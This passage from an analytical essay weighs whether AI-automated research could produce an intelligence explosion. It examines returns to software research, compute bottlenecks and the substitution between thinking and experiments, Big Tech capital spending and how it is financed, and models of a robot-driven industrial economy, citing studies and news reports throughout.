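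The measure of effort matters just as much. Tadepalli uses the number of staff, which he estimates grew at 0.86 a year. If research effort instead grew at 0.64, the bottom of his range, efficiency returns would be 1.44, and at 1.15 they would be 0.80. Counting staff also leaves out the help they get from AI. If AI raised the value of each person's work by 40 percent in a year when staff grew 2.4-fold, research effort would have grown 3.3-fold, and returns would fall to about 0.77. AI helped less in the earlier years that Tadepalli's data cover, so the correction is probably smaller, but it will grow as AI does more of the work.

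Finally, AI companies' staff, chips and use of AI all grew rapidly at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the gains. Suppose people's thinking makes up 60 percent of research input and compute for experiments makes up the rest, and that this compute doubled every seven months, like the world's stock of AI compute. Combined input would then have grown at about 0.99 a year instead of 0.86, and returns would be 0.93 instead of 1.07. If the company then stopped adding chips, only the thinking could grow, and the relevant returns would be 60 percent of 0.93, or about 0.56.

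By the same data, AI research is slightly above the threshold if staff produced all the progress, and far below it if growing experiments produced much of it. Telling these explanations apart would require data from a period when research chips stayed constant while staff and AI assistance kept growing. Tadepalli's historical figures and METR's both come from years when compute was also growing.

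## Whether better thinking can replace more computing power

A company that automates its research on a fixed stock of chips soon has far more researchers, but no more computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with compute for running the AI researchers and for training the finished models. Whether progress could still keep accelerating depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

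### A laboratory with too many researchers

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. AI then gives it 100,000 researchers but no more chips. If every idea needs its own experiment and nobody can tell beforehand which ideas are good, the extra researchers wait for chips and the laboratory learns no more than before. In that case, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is zero. But the waiting researchers could reread old results, design one experiment to answer three questions, or stop a failing run early. The more they can learn in these ways, the higher the elasticity.

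The table shows how much research the laboratory gets done, as a multiple of its starting level, when the number of experiments stays fixed and both inputs begin with equal weight.

| Elasticity | 1,000 times as much thinking | 1,000,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 | None |

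In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson notes that with an elasticity of 0.83, even an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster than it is today.

A limited gain can still be large. Suppose that software has been doubling in efficiency every 100 days, that progress suddenly becomes 32 times as fast, and that improvements then get harder to find at the rate used earlier, with *b* at 0.5. The first doubling takes about three days and the tenth about 71. Together, the ten doublings make software about 1,000 times more efficient in less than eight months, compared with 2.7 years at 100 days each. But each doubling takes longer than the last, and the eleventh takes 100 days, as long as a doubling took before the speed-up.

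Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what a software-only explosion requires once AI can fully replace human researchers. In terms of *r*, the returns to software research, their conditions are:

- If the elasticity is above 1, *r* has to be above 1.
- If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight of thinking in research has to be above 1.
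- If it is below 1, improvements have to get easier to find as software gets better. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The simulation by Davidson and Houlden assumes an elasticity of 1, which means that thinking keeps the same weight however abundant it becomes. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put that weight at only about a third, because they estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. This cuts the relevant returns to a third of *r*, which brings all of their own estimates below 1.

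### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If wages double relative to the price of computing, the elasticity is above 1 if companies respond by using more than twice as much compute per researcher, and below 1 if they use less than twice as much.

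The first estimate is 2.58, which means such a doubling leads companies to use about six times as much compute per researcher. Compute and thinking would then be good substitutes. The second estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

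Both estimates use the same 27 yearly observations but differ in what they count as an experiment. If a company's research compute grows tenfold while training its best models also takes ten times as much compute, the first estimate counts ten times as much experimental input. The second counts only experiments close to the size of the best models, and the company can run no more of those than before. By the second measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies have devoted a growing share of their spending to them, as people tend to do with things they cannot replace.

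The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also guarantees that training compute explains most of the variation in research compute, which leaves little for wages and prices to explain and probably biases the estimate towards zero.

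Later evidence does not fit the one-third rule well. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimate based on the one-third rule if the true ratio stayed constant within each company, but nobody has shown that it did.

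The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, which is within the margin of error. Companies may also have bought more chips per researcher because they had discovered that larger models work better, rather than because chips were replacing human work. The data therefore leave the elasticity unknown. If the second version is closer to the truth, software could not outpace the supply of compute for long, and an intelligence explosion would need growing inputs.

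### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Compute might limit progress even if researchers needed very few experiments, because some algorithms show their full advantage only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a published estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace this gain to particular innovations.

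They first took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, swapped out one component at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. They tested activation functions (which shape the signal each artificial neuron passes on), ways of encoding word order, normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), learning rate schedules, and optimisers. Most of these improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Together with the switch to the Transformer itself, they made small models 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times.

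Next they trained a range of sizes of Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 2023 levels of training compute and estimate that early Transformers were 352 times as efficient as LSTMs at that scale.

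The other gain that depends on scale came from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it had improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Everything in their reconstruction besides the Transformer and this correction contributes another factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360, or nearly twelve doublings. About ten of those doublings came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. For very small training runs, the whole period's progress might amount to a factor of only 20.

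A company could therefore record years of algorithmic progress without discovering anything. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a modern Transformer that developers train with more compute every year but never redesign. Its efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against a slightly older Transformer. If the training runs stopped growing, the apparent progress would stop too. Epoch AI points out that existing models of a software explosion leave out this effect, so they overstate the returns to research effort by counting progress that came from larger training runs.

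The result depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest network tested had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The 2023 training runs were at least ten thousand times larger than the experiments, so a small error in the measured trend would change the figure of 352 considerably. The reconstruction also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data.

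Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compare improvements in model design since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with improvements in training text. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data accounts for most of the progress up to 2024. A company might keep improving its data without larger training runs, which would strengthen the case for a software-only explosion. Epoch AI cautions that gains from data could also depend on scale. But it observes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

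### GPT-5 and the cost of experiments

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, yet it did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. New methods of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text, made this possible. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that spends $2 million on post-training could now cut its spending on the first stage from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance.

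This shows that a better model does not always need a larger final training run. But OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took a tenth of this spending in 2024. At that share, halving the cost of final runs would free only 5 percent of the total.

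Epoch AI also explains that OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a larger model because it lacked the time or compute for the necessary experiments, or the training data. GPT-5 is therefore evidence that a good idea can replace a lot of training compute, but also that testing such ideas takes a lot of compute.

Efficiency and training compute have both been growing quickly, and estimates of the first are much less certain.

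| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, mostly of pretraining, in four studies | 3 to 16 times, with error ranges from about 1.1 to 300 | Epoch AI |
| Efficiency including post-training, an informal guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | Epoch AI |
| Efficiency from 2012 to 2023, rebuilt from individual innovations | about 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
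| Training compute of the largest models | 5 times | Epoch AI |

Tadepalli's central value for efficiency growth, 2.5 times a year, is near the bottom of this range. At 10 times a year, his efficiency returns would be about 2.7 instead of 1.07. But the higher estimates come from years when training runs were growing, and they generally assume that an innovation gives the same gain at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly and leaves the comparison of gains at different training budgets to future work. None of these figures shows how fast efficiency would grow if compute stayed fixed.

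### Ways to need less compute for experiments

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed stock of chips is to run smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for this. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a leading model, they can run a thousand times as many. A one-off gain does not change the long-run result. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, the number of useful experiments could keep rising on the same chips.

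Past innovations offer some evidence that better thinking can replace more computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half came from papers whose experiments used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and a quarter used almost none. However, Barnett counts only the compute reported in successful papers, which leaves out failed experiments and later tests at full size. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers may have needed the extra compute or simply used it because they had the chips.

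A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Henry Josephson's essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* points out that researchers may be able to find an innovation at small scale even if it works best at large scale. The Transformer and two other major advances all came from experiments about ten million times smaller than the leading training runs. Work by Gundlach and colleagues partly supports this, since the Transformer's growing advantage was already visible in their tiny models. But the Chinchilla correction shows that small experiments can also mislead. Developers had been following an earlier rule for dividing up compute, which was wrong partly because it came from models that were too small. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

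AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this ability separately from programming. Each model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours on a single chip. The study compared 20 models with the best attempts of 24 human experts on eight research tasks. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching their result in roughly 17 hours instead of 40.

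Among leading models, this advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025, faster than the supply of chips has grown. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone would cause an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent, though they call this substitution naive. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute, has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. The tasks also give quick feedback on one chip, so they do not test whether a model can make progress without experiments near the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate finds the bottleneck in those large experiments.

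*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that more powerful chips did not help a research agent that had to carry out whole projects. The average score an automated reviewer gave its papers went from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that the agent was limited by poor experimental design, not compute. One would expect this result in a laboratory with plenty of chips and weak researchers, so it is little evidence of what brilliant researchers could do with too few chips.

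A third possibility is to predict an experiment's outcome without running it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave systems descriptions of two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of tests. General-purpose models of the time did no better than chance, while a specially trained system was right 63.6 percent of the time. A laboratory that could test only one idea from each of 100 pairs would pick the better one about 64 times using this system, instead of 50 by chance. That is useful, but far from a replacement for experiments. Researchers have since tried harder versions of the task. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asks five leading models to predict numerical scores for 288 ideas, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) examines whether predictions carry over to research settings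 for which the model has no past results.

Finally, better algorithms can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought argues that they have done so in the past, and that progress could therefore keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that if the company uses the same algorithms to build more capable models, it can't run more near-frontier experiments, because those experiments have to grow with the models. Researchers benefit from the reduction only as long as they can learn from experiments that fall further and further behind the best models.

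TasteVal and past small experiments show that better thinking saves some compute, so an elasticity of zero is hard to believe. They do not establish an elasticity above 1 across a thousandfold increase in thinking. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this more directly by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how many innovations they produce. They also propose checking how well algorithms from small training runs work in large ones, but doing this at the scale of the leading models would take enough compute to train one, which few organisations have.

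## How long AI spending can outgrow the economy

If AI researchers still need to run experiments, their company has to keep buying computing power. Whether that requires explosive economic growth depends on how long money can be shifted from other uses to pay for it.

In January 2011, after a workshop on intelligence explosions, Anders Sandberg wrote to an email list of futurists that he was struck by how confident people were about the speed of such an explosion. He asked which factor would limit it most and suggested seven: the rate of economic growth, available investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and the time signals take to travel at the speed of light.

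In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) answered the two economic items on the list together, concluding that the growth rate "would quickly become irrelevant". They assumed that someone had already built a system that understood its own design and could do an AI researcher's job. Japan's economy was stagnant at the time, but they had no doubt that its government and companies would pay to develop such a system further. Governments would fear that a rival might do so first, and software firms, banks and armies would buy the system's services.

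This explains why investors would want to pay but leaves open how much they could afford. Loosemore and Goertzel imagine entire national economies devoted to the goal, "in the manner of Project Apollo". But at the height of Apollo, NASA's whole budget was only about 0.7 percent of American output. A country can spend that share without growing any faster, but this is little evidence that it could spend ten or twenty times as much.

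### The record so far

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own many of the data centres that AI companies use. The four companies' capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, and after first-quarter earnings they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the plans changed over the year. Where a company gave a range, the table shows its midpoint.

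| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $180 billion | $200 billion |
| Meta | $125 billion | $140 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $645 billion | $730 billion |

These are the companies' forecasts, but the companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Their spending in the third quarter was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Meanwhile, the IMF expects world economic growth to slow from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*.

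So far, Loosemore and Goertzel have been right that large investments in AI do not require economic growth first. The money came sooner than their argument required, because companies began spending on this scale before anyone had a system that could replace AI researchers. They also expected the investment needed to reach such a system to keep falling. That is harder to judge, because the cost of any given level of performance has fallen while each further gain has become more expensive.

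### The ceiling

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates. The four companies' planned spending, about $730 billion, is 0.58 percent of that. The table shows how many years this spending would take to reach a larger share if world output did not grow.

| Growth of spending per year | Years to 5% of output | Years to 10% | Years to 20% |
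|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.8 | 15.6 | 19.4 |
| 37% | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| 77% | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 300% (fourfold) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

If AI spending grows by 77 percent a year, it reaches a tenth of world output in five years. Ordinary growth in output, at 5 percent a year in dollars, would delay that by only half a year.

Changing the ceiling also has a limited effect on the timing. Doubling it from 10 to 20 percent adds only the time that spending takes to double, which is 1.2 years at the 2026 rate. Errors in the starting figure have a similarly limited effect. Some of the $730 billion is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only about 65 percent of its capital spending in the third quarter. If just half of the total is for AI, spending would reach the ceiling 1.2 years later.

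But the total leaves out other big spenders, including Oracle, the Chinese companies and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

The growth rate matters much more, and analysts expect it to fall. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, an increase of about 37 percent. Longer-term forecasts imply a greater slowdown. Forecasts of spending by the four companies and Oracle total $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence figures reported in 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). If they spend about $800 billion in 2026, that total implies that their spending would grow just under 20 percent a year and reach about 1 percent of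 world output in 2030. On this path AI spending would stay far below the ceiling this decade, but the supply of computing power for AI would also grow much more slowly than it has recently.

### Earlier investment booms

The ceiling of 10 percent of output is a round-number assumption. The world invests about a quarter of its output, including in housing and power stations, so AI at 10 percent would take two-fifths of all investment unless people consumed less. Past booms give some idea of how high the share can go. The figures below are approximate, and the last row compares the four companies' worldwide spending with US output of about $32 trillion, which overstates their use of the US economy because some of that spending is abroad.

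| Episode | Share of national output |
|---|---|
| NASA's budget, United States, 1966 | 0.7% |
| Railway building, Britain, 1847 | 7% |
| Military spending, United States, 1944 | 40% |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | 2.3% |

By this measure, AI spending is already more than three times as large as the Apollo-era space programme. If it grew 77 percent a year, it would match the British railway boom in about two years.

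The railways are the closest precedent because private investors paid for them in the hope of profit. They show that a market economy can shift several percent of its output into one new technology within a few years. But many lines earned less than investors had expected, and construction spending had fallen steeply by 1850, although the railways stayed in use.

Wartime mobilisation went much further, but the US government raised taxes, rationed consumer goods and stopped the production of civilian cars, none of which AI companies can do. The economy also grew by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, as factories and workers left idle by the Depression came back into use. A share of 40 percent is therefore possible in an emergency, but the war is poor evidence that investors could move that much into AI in an economy growing at 3 percent.

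Politics may limit spending well below either figure. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* interprets the 2026 American midterm elections as a vote for stricter rules on data centres. Voters who would accept slightly higher electricity bills for AI may object if their bills double.

### Who pays

The large technology companies could at first build data centres with the profits from their other businesses, but those profits are no longer enough. Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט*, citing an analysis by Reuters, reports that the four companies and Oracle invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion in cash from their operations. Investment had never before exceeded operating cash in the data, which begin in 2011.

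The companies funded their AI spending partly by cutting dividends and share buybacks from 27.4 percent of operating cash to 9.3 percent. This is reallocation, because money that shareholders would have spent or invested elsewhere now pays for chips. But once a company has stopped these payouts, its spending can outgrow its income only if it borrows or issues new shares.

Investors seem willing to fund AI spending for now. Microsoft's $25 billion bond sale attracted orders of about $115 billion, but S&P changed the outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative. Alphabet lost $500 billion of its market value in a day, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Investors were worried about its search business as well as its AI spending. Moody's, cited by Key4biz, warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow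 the spending.

Lenders expect repayment, so revenue from AI has to grow too. Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time in October 2026, in the filing for its planned share sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. American rules require auditors to check the annual figures in such a filing, but not the half-year figures. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, mostly because notes that investors can convert into shares rose in value. Its operating loss was $0.7 billion. Computing and other infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, a little over half of revenue.

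Public information about OpenAI's revenue comes only from statements and press reports. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and no audited accounts are available to confirm the figure.

Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, or about $46 billion a year. At that rate, the commitments equal about 17 years of revenue. If Anthropic spread them evenly over eight years, it would pay $100 billion a year, more than twice what it was earning. Its revenue has been growing fast enough to close that gap quickly, but Mowshowitz believes growth slowed in the third quarter. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,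 put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year.

Adding these sums to the spending of the big four would count some money twice. When Anthropic rents chips from Google or Amazon, its payments help to pay for data centres already included in those companies' totals. Some suppliers also finance their customers. Nvidia, for example, said it would invest $3 billion in Meta's share sale. These deals can speed up construction, but eventually people and firms outside the AI industry have to buy enough of what it produces.

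### How much revenue the ceiling requires

Alphabet spends about 65 percent of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40, according to its third-quarter results, which Fitzgerald quotes. If a year's spending of $730 billion is divided the same way and the average data centre lasts 20 years, what it buys loses roughly $92 billion of its value every year through wear and ageing, and companies would have to buy about that much to replace it.

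If spending grows by 77 percent a year until it reaches a tenth of world output in 2031, the four companies will by then have spent about $28 trillion since the start of 2026. Depreciation alone would be about $3.5 trillion a year, or 2.8 percent of today's world output. Revenue would have to cover that, plus electricity, staff and a return for investors. Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn roughly $120 billion a year, if the report about OpenAI is right.

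Even this understates what staying at the ceiling would take. While spending is growing fast, most equipment is new, and companies have not yet recorded its full cost as an expense. If spending then levels off, depreciation rises until it equals spending, so customers would eventually have to pay the industry more than a tenth of world output every year.

Even without economic growth, firms could pay for AI with the wages they no longer have to pay. If wages make up 60 percent of output, the $3.5 trillion is about 5 percent of the world's wage bill. But AI would have to do a lot of work in ordinary firms to earn that much, so a company whose systems only improved one another in a laboratory could not finance the boom for long.

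Economic growth alone would contribute little, on the IMF's figures. If AI investment pays off well, world output in 2029 would be 0.6 percent higher than in the IMF's main forecast, according to 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). That gain is nearly $900 billion a year, about a fifth more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026. Even if customers paid all of it to the AI industry, it would support spending at roughly the present level. This understates the total gain from AI, because the main forecast already includes some of it. Still, it suggests that for the next few years most of the money will have to be diverted from other uses.

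Better software could let the same chips serve more customers. Meta says its Muse model is expensive to run and that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Meta is right and demand holds up, revenue could grow much faster than the stock of chips.

Chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time, so a company that moves too many of them to research loses the income that would have paid for new ones.

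### What the money could buy

The period when AI spending can outgrow the economy matters most if *r*, the returns to software research, is below 1, because software progress then slows without extra chips.

If spending grows by 77 percent a year from 2026 to 2031 and computing prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumes, annual spending rises about 17-fold and each dollar buys nearly six times as much computing power. Companies would then buy roughly 100 times as much computing power in 2031 as in 2026. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it doubles about every 276 days, or nine months, compared with every seven months recently.

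Once AI spending reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If output rises by 5 percent a year and the price of compute still halves every two years, compute would then double only about every 640 days. When AI does all the research, the earlier formula relating compute to software gives the pace of software progress that each rate of compute growth can sustain.

| Returns to software research | Time for software to double before the ceiling | Time for software to double at the ceiling |
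|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31 days | 71 days |
| 0.8 | 69 days | 160 days |
| 0.5 | 276 days | 640 days |

Software would approach these rates gradually. With *r* at 0.8, and starting from one doubling every 100 days, it would double between 18 and 26 times in the five years, improving at least 200,000-fold. That is about half of the 40 doublings in Forethought's midpoint estimate of what is possible. With *r* at 0.5, progress would slow throughout the period.

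So reallocation could pay for a great deal of progress if returns are only a little below 1. But that progress would be fast and nearly steady, not an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example with *r* at 0.8, accelerating through the first ten doublings of software takes 32 times as much computing power within two years. If the price of computing halves in that time, spending has to rise 16-fold, or fourfold each year. AI spending would then go from 0.58 percent of world output to about 9 percent.

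That would use up almost the whole window, even if manufacturers could supply the chips that quickly. The next ten doublings would need another 32-fold increase in only one year, but just doubling AI's share would bring it to 18 percent of output. With returns at that level, total output would have to start growing explosively within about two years for the acceleration to continue.

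## How fast an automated economy could grow

If an intelligence explosion requires explosive growth in total output, AI might produce that growth through an industrial loop. AI systems could control robots that build mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories, which would then supply the parts for more robots and more of these facilities.

As in the earlier models, scarce human labour keeps the loop weak today. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have nobody to staff them. He assumes that AI can do mental work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could then do physical work too. People have long used remote-controlled machines to handle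 radioactive material and perform surgery, so he thinks the machines mainly lack a cheap operator. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The argument is convincing for factory work with purpose-built tools, but less so for jobs such as rewiring an old house, where touch and improvisation matter more.

### How quickly the loop could double

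Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, thinks the growth of an automated economy would depend on how fast machines could copy all its components. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* summarises his comparison with living things. Some complex organisms copy themselves within days, so an economy that doubles every few months "could be a conservative estimate".

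Organisms show that physics allows complicated systems to copy themselves quickly, which is good evidence about what some future technology might achieve but weak evidence about factories like today's. A fly eats food that other organisms have already made, whereas a robot economy has to start from ore. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better comparison because it can double in about two days using sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. But it grows at room temperature from common elements and does not have to smelt steel or purify silicon.

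Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing has so far raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, because computers could do few of the economy's tasks. He expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI becomes able to replace people in every kind of work. Neither his forecast nor Hanson's depends on machines much cleverer than people.

Forethought expects the loop to develop in three stages, described in *The Industrial Explosion*. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Finally, very small machines assemble goods with atomic precision. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week. Nobody has built the technology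 for the last stage, so the annual figure is the better one to compare with existing industry.

Binder does this with input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from the others. The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which opens his technical series, has four steps:

1. Record what each of about 400 industries needs to produce a dollar's worth of goods, including steel, electricity and machinery.
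2. Add the equipment each industry must hold and the rate at which it wears out.
3. Replace wages with the cost of robots and computing.
4. Find the mix of industries in which everything can grow at the same rate when the economy reinvests all its output.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate. The table gives the resulting doubling times, allowing for poorer ores, costlier energy, and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

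| Use of output | Factories at emergency capacity | Factories running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Economy reinvests everything | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| People consume part of it | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder expects a robot economy to run its factories between these two levels. Even if robots and computing cost ten times his central estimates, the economy still doubles in just over two years at today's factory hours, before the allowances for ores and delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives each industry its own construction delay, which hardly changes the growth rate.

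Energy matters more. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* compares an economy using current technology with one that runs on solar electricity. With solar, the maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 17.

These calculations hold technology fixed except for the automation itself, so better designs could make the loop faster. But they also assume an economy that has already shifted towards heavy industry, so they don't show how soon such an economy will exist.

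### Hanson's slow and fast growth

Somebody also has to choose to build machines instead of consuming more. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asks when people would invest enough for very fast growth. People prefer to have things sooner, and he puts the reward they want for waiting at about 3 percent a year. If they expect to be richer later, an extra dollar will also be worth less to them then, so they want a higher return. With his standard values,

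required return = 3% + growth of consumption per person

At 2 percent growth, people therefore invest for a return of about 5 percent. In this slow mode, their willingness to save limits growth. Better technology creates more projects worth funding, but mainly raises the share of income that people save. A few very profitable opportunities do not change this, because rivals spend the extra profit racing to be first. Hanson's example is the contest to supply the leading operating system for personal computers.

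In the fast mode, even the worst project people fund earns a very high return. If that return were 60 percent, consumption could grow by 57 percent a year under the equation. People would reinvest nearly all of their return, compared with two-fifths of it when growth is 2 percent and the population is constant. Their existing wealth would then limit investment, because they would already be saving almost as much as they could.

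Hanson estimated that the reinvested share had risen from 13 percent in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995, counting population growth. Extending the trend, he expected the economy to reach the fast mode around 2150. A single technology could cause the switch sooner only if it greatly raised the return on the worst project still being funded. It would have to improve almost every kind of capital, because any kinds left unimproved would become bottlenecks. Nearly free electricity generation, for example, would not be enough, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Investments would also have to benefit people other than the investors on balance, because in his equations people would otherwise have to save more than their whole income. Hanson thought it unlikely that any one technology could meet these conditions quickly.

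AI that can do any job comes closer than earlier technologies to raising the return on every kind of investment, because nearly every investment needs labour. Robot crews would raise the return on an ordinary warehouse as well as on a chip plant. If AI could do only office work, mines and building sites would still need people, and Hanson's objection would apply. The switch to fast growth therefore depends on robots that can do most physical work.

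People's attitudes still affect growth in the fast mode. Suppose the machines return 59 percent a year, Binder's maximum at emergency capacity, and investors receive all of it. With Hanson's values, consumption can grow by 56 percent a year. If the value of extra income, as people get richer, falls twice as steeply as Hanson assumes, consumption grows by only 28 percent. Even that is close to explosive growth, so impatience alone would probably not keep a fully automated economy slow.

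### Objections to explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine objections and rates how likely each is to keep growth below 30 percent a year once AI can replace people in most or all work. The table covers the objections most directly relevant to the industrial loop. Erdil and Besiroglu rate land, energy and capital together.

| Objection | Main reply | Will it block explosive growth? |
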